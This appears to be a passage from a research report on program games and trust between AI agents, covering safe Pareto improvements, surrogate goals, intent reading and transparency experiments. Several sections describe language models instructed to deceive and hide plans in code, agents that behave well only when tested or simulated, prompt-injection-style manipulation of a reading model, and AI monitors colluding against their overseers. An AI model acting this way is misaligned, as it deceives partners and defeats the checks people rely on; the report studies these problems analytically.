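But an agent with a longer list is easier to exploit. If one agent accepts either concert and the other accepts only Stravinsky, they always go to Stravinsky. The table shows the resulting incentives, assuming two flexible agents go to each concert half the time.

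| | Second is flexible | Second insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, like the race to commit to an unequal program. Even an agent that agrees the other's standard is reasonable gains by insisting on its own if it expects the other to give way, so discussing fairness may not end the dispute. One proposal is to train agents to deliberate together about which principles to use. Language models are better suited to this than the agents of 2021 were, but they can also disagree about how to settle a disagreement.

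### Agreeing only on what happens after a clash

Two agents that cannot agree on a fair deal may still both prefer a less damaging clash. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea introduced by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, changes how the agents play so that every player does at least as well as before, whatever the original outcome would have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have. Both would avoid the fighting, and neither would have to accept the other's claim.

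Agreeing on one fixed deal beforehand is harder, because players may disagree about what would happen without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this even if they don't.

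In a program game described by DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people have AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each person expects the other to submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always demands its own. Each person's best reply is then a program that always demands their favourite slot. If both submit one, the assistants choose different slots and both people get 0.

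To avoid this, each person can put their original program, the default, inside a renegotiation program. This program first checks whether the other program is of the same kind. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs specify the same better outcome, they play it. Otherwise, each plays its default. If both programs replace every clash with Slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0 from a clash, and each still has a chance that the other will accept their favourite slot.

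This seems to shift the disagreement to the choice of replacement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, after which both programs play an outcome from the overlap. Each program's set can depend on the other program's rule for choosing its own. If it couldn't, a program that always offered a modest compromise might have to settle for that compromise against an opponent that would have accepted less.

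They prove that, under certain assumptions, players always do at least as well by submitting programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the concert game, this guarantees the first player 2, its payoff from Stravinsky, and the second player 1, its payoff from Bach, instead of 0 each. The agents could reach these payoffs with a shared random device that sends them both to Bach a third of the time, both to Stravinsky a third of the time, and to different concerts otherwise.

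Each player thus gets as much after a clash as it would have by giving way. This makes the compromise safe to offer, because the other player gets no more than it would have in its least favourite efficient deal and so has no new reason to hold out for something better.

The guarantee can't be raised in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may finish barely above the minimum even after many rounds of renegotiation with some improvement in each. This happens if each player expects a very generous offer from the other in the last round and so concedes almost nothing before then.

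### What safe Pareto improvements assume

In their peer-reviewed AAMAS 2025 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge several idealised assumptions. They assume that the players take part in the program game, know each other's payoffs, can read each other's source code exactly, and can check that another program follows the right template. They also assume that when two programs have the same expected payoff, players choose the one that is more willing to renegotiate.

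The template brings back a mild version of the extra-space problem. Two renegotiation programs with different defaults can recognise each other, but if their designers used different templates, both may fall back on their defaults and clash. The programs also need the same rule for picking an outcome from the overlap between their sets of acceptable outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a common programming language, because players can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule and so have no reason to prefer one. An agent that reads intent could help with mismatched templates, since it could recognise a renegotiation program whatever its wording.

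The strongest assumption DiGiovanni and colleagues make is that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. This seems reasonable between two players who care only about their own payoffs, since renegotiating can only help them. But second-order norms punish certain kinds of leniency. A strategy like Cooperation coalition might treat willingness to settle with an aggressive bargainer as rewarding aggression, and take from anyone who showed it. DiGiovanni and colleagues list as an open question what conditions would break their assumptions.

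The guarantee also doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Either outcome where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 is efficient, because no other outcome gives the first player as much. Each player's minimum is therefore 0, less than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. The same is true of the feud between Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, where each gets 4.11 and the minimum is 3.43.

Renegotiation can still help in both cases if both sides name mutual cooperation as the replacement. Two CliqueBots that differ by an extra space would cooperate if each were the default inside a matching renegotiation program. In the feud, however, the strategies' designers might not want this. Chivalry protects Generous only by making strategies that take from Generous lose 3.43. If Chivalry agreed to share with all such strategies willing to renegotiate, those strategies could exploit Generous without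 penalty.

Making a clash less harmful can also lead agents to bargain harder. Suppose each agent in the concert game can insist or be flexible, with the payoffs in the table above. In one equilibrium, each insists a third of the time, and they average 2.67 and 1.33. If a safe Pareto improvement replaces every clash with the guaranteed payoffs of 2 and 1, insisting is never worse than being flexible, and it is better whenever the other agent is flexible. If both then always insist, they get 2 and 1, so each gets less than before.

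This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare the outcomes of given default programs with and without renegotiation. But it means a change that is safe for every pair of programs may not be safe once designers choose new programs in response.

### Keeping the bargaining incentives

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this difficulty by improving every outcome in the same proportion, which keeps the incentives the same. The players commit to playing a substitute, called a token game, whose result determines what they really do. In the example below, the second player has a third action, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0 whatever the first player does. The second player would never choose Concede, because swerving always gives them more, so it doesn't appear in the table.

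| First player, second player | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. If the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second actually plays Concede and the first gives it 3 of its 8, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. Because the two games have the same structure, a player who would have dared in one should dare in the other. Players who disagree completely about who would have swerved can still agree that the token game is better.

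The extra value comes from Concede, which raises the maximum joint payoff from 6 to 8. Without it, every outcome except the crash is already efficient, so no commitment could improve the payoffs 5, 3 and 1. A proportional rule that leaves those payoffs unchanged must also leave the crash at −9. Token games therefore help only in some bargaining problems, although Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that they are possible much more often in randomly generated games when players can pay each other. Token games also require binding joint commitments and rely on people treating two games with the same structure in the same way.

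### Deflecting a threat

A simpler form of safe Pareto improvement needs only one player to commit. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested it on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, so that it minds Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the $100 instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

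Bob's agent has to respond to the threat to burn money as it would to a threat that harms Bob. Understanding the scheme makes this harder, because an agent that knows the purpose of the surrogate goal also knows that burning money does Bob no harm, so it may be less inclined to give in. Alice would then have no reason to switch to the harmless threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore divided the task among three separate prompts. With the first, a model checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, and with the second, it rewrites that threat as an ordinary one. With the third, a model makes a decision based only on the rewritten version, which doesn't show that the original threat was harmless.

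In tests on 101 scenarios, this method and fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, matched the responses to ordinary threats about equally well. Both did far better than explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt, and the separate prompts had the fewest side effects on the model's behaviour elsewhere. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would keep to a surrogate goal whose purpose they understand. The scheme also works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares as much about burned money as about hostile adverts.

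## When is it rational to act on an intent that cannot be proved?

An agent can judge that another agent's purpose is cooperative, accept its norms, and still be wrong about that purpose. A proof would remove the doubt, but nobody can produce one for many opponents, including most agents built on large neural networks. The agent then has to decide how sure it must be before it cooperates, which depends mostly on how much it would lose by being wrong.

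### The trust threshold

Suppose the other agent is a true reciprocator with probability *q* and otherwise an exploiter, which always defects. Suppose also that a reciprocator can always tell when an agent is about to defect on it. An agent that cooperates gets R from a reciprocator and S from an exploiter, so it averages *q*R + (1 − *q*)S. An agent that defects gets P from either. Cooperating is therefore better when

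*q* > (P − S) / (R − S).

At the payoffs used here, this threshold is 1/3. The agent risks 1 to gain 2, so cooperating can be worthwhile even if it thinks the other is probably an exploiter. The threshold rises quickly as S, the payoff for being exploited, falls. It is 50% if S is −1, about 85% if S is −10, and about 98% if S is −100, where the agent risks 101 to gain the same 2.

At the standard payoffs, the threshold is 1/3 only if reciprocators always detect defectors. If a reciprocator notices a planned defection only 75% of the time, a defector sometimes gets 5 from it, and the threshold rises to 1/2. If it notices half the time or less, defecting is at least as good as cooperating at any value of *q*. A reciprocator that can't recognise defectors therefore gives selfish agents no reason to cooperate with it, however obvious its good intentions are.

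The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives a general version of this comparison, using the probability that the other player cooperates given each of one's own moves. Such reasoning is controversial when the players are exact copies, but that controversy doesn't arise with a reciprocator that reads its opponent, because the opponent's rule then affects what the reciprocator does.

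The philosopher David Gauthier proposed an agent, the constrained maximiser, that follows the same threshold. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reduces the definition to a rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent estimates how likely the other is to cooperate, and cooperates if it expects to get more that way than from mutual defection. It ignores the 5 it could get by exploiting a cooperator. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be such an agent if others can see what kind of agent one is.

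### Misreading and stakes

Suppose two true reciprocators meet, and each independently reads the other correctly 95% of the time. A reciprocator that misreads its partner takes it for an exploiter and defects. Both read correctly in 90.25% of encounters, exactly one misreads in 9.5%, and both misread in 0.25%.

At the standard payoffs, each agent averages about 2.95, almost as much as the 3 they would get if they never made mistakes. If S is −100, each averages about −1.8, which is worse than the 1 they would get by never cooperating. The error rate is the same in both cases, so caution is sensible in the second because the stakes are higher.

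At the standard payoffs, even two reciprocators that read each other no better than a coin toss would average 2.25. If S is −100, each must misread less than about 2% of the time for cooperation to beat mutual defection. The best score on SPARC, 88%, is well below the roughly 98% accuracy this requires, although the benchmark measures a different skill and tested older models. Improvements also matter much more when the stakes are high. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% adds about 0.04 to the average at the standard payoffs, but 3.8 if S is −100.

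The calculation assumes that the two agents' mistakes are independent. If both always misread each other in the same encounters, they defect together and neither exploits the other, so the average is 2.9 whether S is 0 or −100. Two agents that use the same language model to read intent may be closer to this case, because a model that misreads one of them may also misread the other. When S is very low, agreement between the readers could then matter more than their accuracy.

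### Why a cooperative appearance attracts imitators

These calculations treat *q* as a fixed number. Mintoff objects to the same assumption in Gauthier's argument, because the other agents are also choosing what kind of agent to be. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) corrected Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation and limits on how well agents can read each other. He still found it defective, and suggested that it applies only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers.

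Among agents that adapt, *q* depends on what readers do. If readers cooperate with agents that look cooperative, an exploiter that looks cooperative gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models this problem for people who pass as members of a group they don't belong to, such as a minor who uses a fake driving licence to buy alcohol. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief.

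Let β be the share of exploiters in the population and *f* the share of exploiters that copy the reciprocators' appearance. If every reciprocator has that appearance, the probability that an agent with it is genuine is

(1 − β) / (1 − β + β*f*).

The table applies this to a population in which 80% of agents are exploiters.

| Exploiters that copy the appearance | Chance that a cooperative-looking agent is genuine |
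|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| All | 20% |

At the standard payoffs, readers should keep cooperating until half the exploiters have learned to copy genuine reciprocators. If S is −100, they should stop when about one exploiter in 200 has done so. The genuine reciprocators then lose as well, because readers defect on every agent that looks like them.

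Evidence is hard to imitate only if exploiters can't produce it or would lose more by producing it than they would gain. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes the green beard effect from evolutionary biology, in which a gene makes people grow green beards and act altruistically towards anyone with a green beard. This works because people without the gene can't grow the beard. Biologists debate whether the effect occurs in nature. A friendly comment in a program is much easier to copy than such a beard.

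An agent that copies a reciprocator's whole program and runs it becomes a reciprocator, so an exploiter has to copy the parts that readers rely on while changing the part that decides its move. As Oesterheld recalls, the entry that won the early tournament did this by including the expected words and defecting anyway. A reader that follows a program's entire logic is hard to fool this way, but when a program is very long or complicated, readers may have to rely on names, tone or apparent purpose, which makes them much easier to fool.

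An exploiter can also write a text to manipulate the reader, which Glass guarded against by screening strategies by hand. A language model that reads another agent's text may follow instructions in it that it should only assess. If the model is publicly available, the exploiter can test many versions of the text in private and submit one that works.

An agent that reads intent correctly in 95% of ordinary texts might still misread nearly every text from a determined exploiter. Under Bayes' rule, a favourable reading should raise its confidence that the other agent will reciprocate only if reciprocators are more likely than exploiters to receive one.

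### Agents told to deceive

Experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provide some evidence on how well current models do this. They ran repeated games between Kimi K2 agents, some purely score-driven, some cooperative and some deceptive. They instructed the cooperative agents not to manipulate or harm their opponents, but to defend themselves if necessary. They instructed the deceptive agents to consider misleading their opponents wherever that would help, and to conceal any such plan in their code.

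Each match lasted ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each series of ten matches ten times. The model wrote every strategy in prose before turning it into a Python program. GPT-4o could read this prose when it classified the programs, but opponents never saw it. One of its categories was a feint, a program written mainly to mislead.

Only the deceptive agents feinted regularly, and they also tried to exploit others most often. But they did not score substantially better than their opponents in either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the coin-collecting game. Every type generally earned most against the cooperative agents, though the deceptive and purely score-driven agents exploited them only moderately.

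An attempt at deception can fail before it reaches the opponent. In the coin game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a predictable rule, and decided to simulate the opponent's next move and respond to it. In its prose strategy, it planned to hide the simulation behind a decoy function that would look like a simple rule, with a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The published program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and the loop that simulates the opponent is visible. The prompt for writing the code asked for only the function, without comments, which may have removed one of the easiest ways to mislead a reader.

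Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the purely score-driven agents replaced the other two types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. So although deception gave little advantage in individual matches, selection wouldn't necessarily remove it once it was common.

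The result is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over easily to a one-shot game. In a ten-round match, a program that only appears to cooperate reveals this when it first defects. Its opponent can then retaliate in the next round and rewrite its own program before the next match. In a one-shot game, the deceiver needs to succeed only once. Because the programs mostly relied on past moves, the experiment hardly tested whether a deceptive text could fool a reader. Kimi K2 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at both deceiving and detecting deception.

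### Proof against judgement

An agent that demands a sound proof before cooperating can err only by defecting on cooperative agents that it can't prove anything about. An agent that relies on judgement can also err by cooperating with an exploiter. Suppose half the population are reciprocators, which detect a planned defection, and half are exploiters. One agent demands proof and can get it for one reciprocator in ten. Another relies on judgement, which is wrong 5% of the time about either type. The table gives their average payoffs.

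| Agent | S = 0 | S = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Demands proof | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Relies on judgement | 1.93 | −0.58 |
| Relies on judgement, after exploiters learn to pass | 1.45 | −48.55 |

At the standard payoffs, relying on judgement is clearly better than demanding proof. The agent that demands proof would catch up only if it could get proofs for more than 92% of reciprocators. If S is −100, even an agent that never cooperates does better than one that relies on judgement. The last row assumes that every exploiter has found a text that the reader accepts. This doesn't affect the agent that demands proof, because no text can produce a sound proof of something false.

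A principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, might require proof partly because it bears the loss from a bad decision but usually can't check the judgement behind it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give the examples of a personal finance agent that holds the keys to someone's bank account and a customer-service agent that shouldn't bend the company's returns policy for an unusually persistent caller. A fixed rule may turn away some deserving customers, but callers can't change it by persisting. A principal whose agent makes many small, reversible deals would lose more through such refusals than through occasional exploitation, so it should prefer judgement to a fixed rule.

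A proof about a fixed program can also establish what the program will do, provided that it is the program that actually runs. Reading an agent's intent leaves this open, because the agent may sincerely intend to cooperate when it is read and reconsider when the time comes to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks why a player should expect another to carry out a visible intention when the other would benefit from ignoring it. It suggests that transparent agents may be better off if they can commit irrevocably to a rule instead of following whatever intentions they have when they act.

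In practice, a principal may be unable to get such a proof even for simple software. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present verifiability as an advantage of program games, but they did not use formal verification in their experiments, and they leave open whether code written by language models can be given machine-checkable safety proofs. Theorists have made progress on machine-checked frameworks, including one by Duclaux and colleagues, but that work concerns short programs designed for analysis.

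A principal could also combine the two approaches by limiting what the agent may risk on judgement alone. With the 5% error rate and the equal mix of reciprocators and exploiters used above, judgement beats never cooperating if S is above about −37. If exploiters have learned to pass, S must be above about −0.9. The limit should therefore depend on how hard exploiters are likely to try to pass, as well as on how well the reader performs in tests.

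### When both agents are cautious

Even with no exploiters present, two agents can defect on each other because each expects the other to be cautious. Suppose S is −100, both agents are reciprocators, and each is 99% sure that the other is one, which is above the 98% threshold. A reciprocator still cooperates only if it is confident enough. If one agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a reciprocator in the other's place would have too many doubts, it puts the probability of cooperation at only about 94%, and it defects. The other can foresee this, and then has a reason to defect even if it has no doubts of its own.

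This is related to the tie between two behaviour readers. Mintoff finds the same gap in Gauthier's argument, and compares two constrained maximisers to people who each wait for the other to move first. High stakes make the problem worse, because a small doubt can then settle the tie in favour of defection.

The situation resembles the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Game theorists call an outcome risk-dominant if its action does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. A constrained maximiser treats defecting as worth 1 whatever the other does, so mutual defection is risk-dominant for it when S is below −1, while mutual cooperation is risk-dominant at the standard payoffs.

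Reading intent more accurately doesn't solve this. Each agent could be certain that the other is a reciprocator and still be unsure how confident the other is. Messages would help, but exploiters can also send reassuring ones.

Moving in turn would help more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, rational players should have no difficulty cooperating in a stag hunt where one hunter moves first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turn, a reciprocator that moves second can see that the other player has cooperated, so it can cooperate without risk of being exploited. The first player still risks meeting an exploiter, but it no longer has to worry that a reciprocator will defect out of doubt. In the example above, its estimate returns to 99% and it cooperates.

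### Small stakes, graded trust and audits

Another remedy is to start small. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) formalises the common intuition that people build trust through small initial acts of cooperation, and shows that such gestures can overcome mistrust in a social dilemma with many players. Small steps help because they limit the loss from a defection and allow the agent to stop after it. Scaling down the payoffs is not enough by itself, because dividing them all by 100 leaves the threshold at 98%.

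Suppose two agents divide the dangerous game into 100 equal parts, and each stops cooperating once the other defects. Two reciprocators still get 3 each in total. If an exploiter defects at once, its partner loses 1 in the first part and gains 0.99 from mutual defection in the other 99, ending with −0.01 instead of −100. The threshold falls from 98% to about 34%. An exploiter that waits until the last part does even less damage, because its partner has already gained 2.97 and ends with 1.97.

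This works only if the parts stay small. If the agents play one small game and then the full one, a patient exploiter will cooperate in the first and defect in the second. Some deals also can't be divided. An agent can pay for a delivery in instalments, but it can't reveal a password one part at a time without eventually giving the other side everything.

An agent can also trust others to varying degrees. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) introduces an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff fully and another player's payoff in proportion to the probability, in its estimate, that the other player values others in the same way. It will give up 1 so that another player gains 3 if that probability is above 1/3. If the other player would gain only 1.5, the probability must be above 2/3.

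The Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a belief of 50% and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action it observes, allowing for occasional mistakes. It concludes that a player who refuses to help for no apparent reason is probably selfish, but that one who refuses after the agent has refused first may only be reciprocating. In evolutionary simulations, it outcompeted Tit for Tat and other fixed strategies and sustained cooperation across a wider range of games and error rates.

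These results support intent reading among agents that meet repeatedly or can observe each other's dealings with third parties. Besides the fixed strategies, the main competitors in the simulations were selfish and altruistic players, not exploiters posing as reciprocators. Graded trust also requires graded actions. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma offers only cooperation and defection, although an agent could cooperate with some probability.

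The third remedy is to monitor the partner. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) treats trust as a decision to monitor a partner less, and so save effort, once it has been cooperative enough. Its simulations suggest that this kind of trust can promote cooperation even when some strategies build trust in order to exploit it.

In a single encounter, an agent can audit the other before playing. Suppose an audit lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, detects 90% of imitators and never flags a genuine reciprocator. By Fearon's formula, the audit is worthwhile at the standard payoffs if more than 11% of cooperative-looking agents are imitators. If S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is −100, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

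Fearon shows that when readers audit some agents but not all, the share of imitators settles at exactly this level. If the share were higher, readers would audit more and imitators would gain less; if it were lower, the reverse would happen. The share depends on how much readers have to lose, not on how much imitators have to gain, so higher stakes can reduce imitation. Fearon suggests that this might help explain why people seem to try to pass as members of another group surprisingly rarely during genocides, despite the extreme stakes.

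For this to work, imitation must be unprofitable when an audit is certain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an imitator that fails an audit gets 1, the same as if it had never tried. One in ten passes and gets 4 more, so imitation adds 0.4 on average. Unless copying lowers their payoff by more than that, all the exploiters will try it. In a population that is half exploiters, with S at −100, an agent that audits everyone would then average about −3.2, so it would do better never to cooperate. A penalty of about 0.45 for each imitator caught would make imitation unprofitable, but somebody outside the game would have to impose it.

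## What changes when agents cannot see each other's workings?

Proofs, audits and close reading all require access to whatever will choose the other agent's move. In program games, each program has this access by assumption, because it receives the other's exact text. Outsiders rarely have comparable access to agents built on neural networks.

### What an outsider can learn about a neural network

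CliqueBot's code is evidence of its designer's purpose, but a neural network has no comparable lines to read. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone who has all the weights can run the network but can't point to the ones that make it cooperate. The weights also don't settle the agent's purpose, since the same model can act for a charity under one prompt and for a swindler under another. Duclaux and colleagues expect that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, will help agents reason about each other. But they name the difference between their short programs and large language models as a main obstacle to applying their theory.

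A prompt is much easier to read, but the reader has to trust that it is the one in use. An owner can publish "cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with you" and run the agent on a different prompt, or run the published prompt and add software that overrides the agent's decision. Even when the owner does neither, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the model. Kundu and colleagues found that different models responded to the same similarity score in different ways.

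Often an outsider can only send an agent inputs and watch what it does. That rules out CliqueBot's comparison and FairBot's proof search, but it is enough for the ε-grounded FairBot, which only has to run its opponent. The outsider can also test the agent statistically. An agent that defects 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 149 independent tests in a row, so a cautious partner playing for high stakes might ask for 150 clean results.

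Such tests are worthless if the agent can tell them from the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that makes a different move without changing what its opponent observes. Suppose both players can do this and some pair of programs cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One player can then swap in a program that looks the same but defects. The opponent's program still cooperates, so the deviator gets 5 instead of 3. The cooperative pair is therefore not an equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, as in the ordinary game.

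An agent can pass black-box testing by behaving well on the test inputs and differently on all others. The ε-grounded FairBot's simulation has the same weakness, because an opponent that recognises when it is being simulated can cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 5. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass raises the same problem for people who must decide how far to trust an AI system. They have to investigate it through behavioural tests, interpretability and simulation, and the system may be optimising for how it appears under those tests.

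### A belief instead of the code

An agent may have only partial information about another, such as which company built it or a single number measuring how similar the two are. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a probability distribution over a fixed list of programs that both players know. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each opponent it might face.

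At one extreme, the map puts 100% on the true opponent, and the result is the usual program game. At the other, it gives the same belief whatever the opponent is, so a program has nothing to respond to, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. Two programs that always defect remain an equilibrium under every map.

The researchers assume a designer controls the map, and they mainly want to prevent cooperation. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another. If each system is tempted to report the other but both would do better if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against the people relying on the check. The conditions that help honest agents overcome a scheme mismatch would also help these agents collude.

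### Eight programs with full information

The experiments use payoffs of 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The trust threshold at these payoffs is 1/3, the same as at the payoffs used elsewhere in this report. The table shows which of the eight programs each one cooperates with when it can read them fully. The "trusting program" cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

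| Program | Cooperates with |
|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | all eight |
| Constant defector | none |
| TitForTatBot | constant cooperator, its copy, OBot, FairBot, trusting program |
| DBot | all except the constant cooperator and its copy |
| OBot | constant cooperator only |
| EBot | TitForTatBot, its copy, OBot, FairBot, trusting program |
| Proof-based FairBot | constant cooperator, TitForTatBot, its copy |
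| Trusting program | constant cooperator, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot, FairBot |

Even with full access to each other's workings, only 8 of the 28 pairs of different programs cooperate in both directions. FairBot and EBot each cooperate with their own copies and defect against the program that always defects. When they meet, EBot cooperates and FairBot defects, because FairBot doesn't find a proof in time that EBot will cooperate. This result assumes an answer to an unsolved question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, the two cooperate.

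The game between the designers has three kinds of equilibrium. In one kind, everyone cooperates and gets 2. In another, everyone defects and gets 0. The third kind is a single equilibrium in which each player submits the constant cooperator half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both sides cooperate in 11 out of 18 encounters there, and the average payoff is 1.5.

Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibrium a population would reach by starting from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs and letting each program spread when it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, the survivors were FairBot, TitForTatBot and the constant cooperator, which all cooperate with one another. FairBot survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%.

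The result held up fairly well when the researchers changed the list of programs. Removing the trusting program made no difference. Adding two programs that each single out one opponent for defection reduced the share of fully cooperative populations to 97.5%. One of them cooperates with the constant defector but defects on FairBot, so the defector scores 3 against it and FairBot scores 0. If FairBot is already rare among defectors, it takes a very long time to spread, and 23 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended. With the opposite assumption about proofs, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

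Selection removed the mismatches in these runs by eliminating programs. EBot never learned to cooperate with FairBot and died out in every run, along with the four other programs that clashed with the survivors. A common standard might plausibly spread this way among agents that people can replace, but the process does not help two agents that belong to different owners and meet only once.

### How much blur cooperation can survive

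In the experiments on partial transparency, each program assigns probabilities to the programs it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution. Under this rule FairBot is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation, because it can assign most of the probability to cooperative programs when its actual opponent is a defector.

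The researchers blurred an opponent's identity in two ways. Behavioural blurring spreads an agent's belief over programs that act like the true opponent, and measures the distance between two programs by how many programs on the list they would treat differently. Syntactic blurring spreads the belief over programs whose code has a similar structure, and measures distance by how many edits it takes to turn one program into the other. A temperature parameter sets the amount of blur.

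The behavioural version shows how blur can make two identical cooperators defect on each other. FairBot treats two of the eight programs differently from TitForTatBot, and two differently from OBot, which defects on nearly everyone. At a temperature of 1, each unit of distance divides a program's weight by about 2.7. A FairBot facing its own copy then receives a belief that puts about 67% on FairBot, 9% each on TitForTatBot, OBot and the trusting program, and the rest on the others. The programs it would cooperate with add up to 77%, so the two copies cooperate at a caution of 0.7 but defect on each other at 0.8.

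To compare the two kinds of blur, Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.5 means the signal provides 1.5 bits. They tested 101 levels of transparency with nine levels of caution.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural blur and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. Below the critical level, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling. To cooperate, programs with a caution of 0.5 needed a transparency of only 0.14 with behavioural blur and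 0.07 with syntactic blur, while programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency. With the opposite assumption about proofs, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single critical level existed.

The failures at low transparency come partly from the threshold rule. A program is at distance zero from itself, so the belief always gives the largest weight to the true opponent, even if only by a tiny margin. A program that looked only at the largest entry in the belief would identify its opponent correctly at every level of transparency above zero. The threshold rule doesn't use this information and treats the belief as ordinary uncertainty. In this model, a reader that understood how its information was produced could cooperate at levels of transparency where the eight programs can't. That advantage would shrink outside the model, where an agent would probably see a noisy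 signal instead of the exact probabilities.

### Are the eight programs strangers to each other?

The researchers drew the programs from a wider collection that includes entries from a 2013 online tournament, programs from earlier papers, and their own. But they rewrote them all in one language, with one proof system and one limit on the length of proofs. Differences in these three things cause many of the mismatches between programs that people write separately.

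The belief model also excludes opponents of an unknown type. A program may be unsure which of the eight it faces, but it knows that it faces one of them and how each behaves. An agent that meets another developer's product has no such list. Both sides in the experiments also used the same transparency map and the same caution, so neither was more trusting or better informed than its opponent.

No program could fake its signal, because the list of programs was fixed and the researchers included no defector with code written to resemble FairBot's. A defector that shared most of a cooperator's structure could easily fake the syntactic signal. The result that more transparency brings more cooperation therefore applies to honest signals. If exploiters can shape what others see, more of the same kind of information may help the exploiters instead.

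### Proving which program is running

Identifying an agent's developer or owner can make its signals harder to fake. A developer can sign its agent's messages with a cryptographic key that nobody else holds, so that anyone can check where they came from. The signature does not show what the agent will do, but it lets a victim know whom to blame. Imitators can then be penalised outside the game, and each developer can acquire a reputation.

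Attestation goes further by verifying the software itself. Some computer chips can sign a statement about the program they have loaded, including its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's contents. An agent that receives this statement can check that the program it read is the one the other side is running, if it trusts the chip's manufacturer. This would expose an owner who publishes one prompt and uses another.

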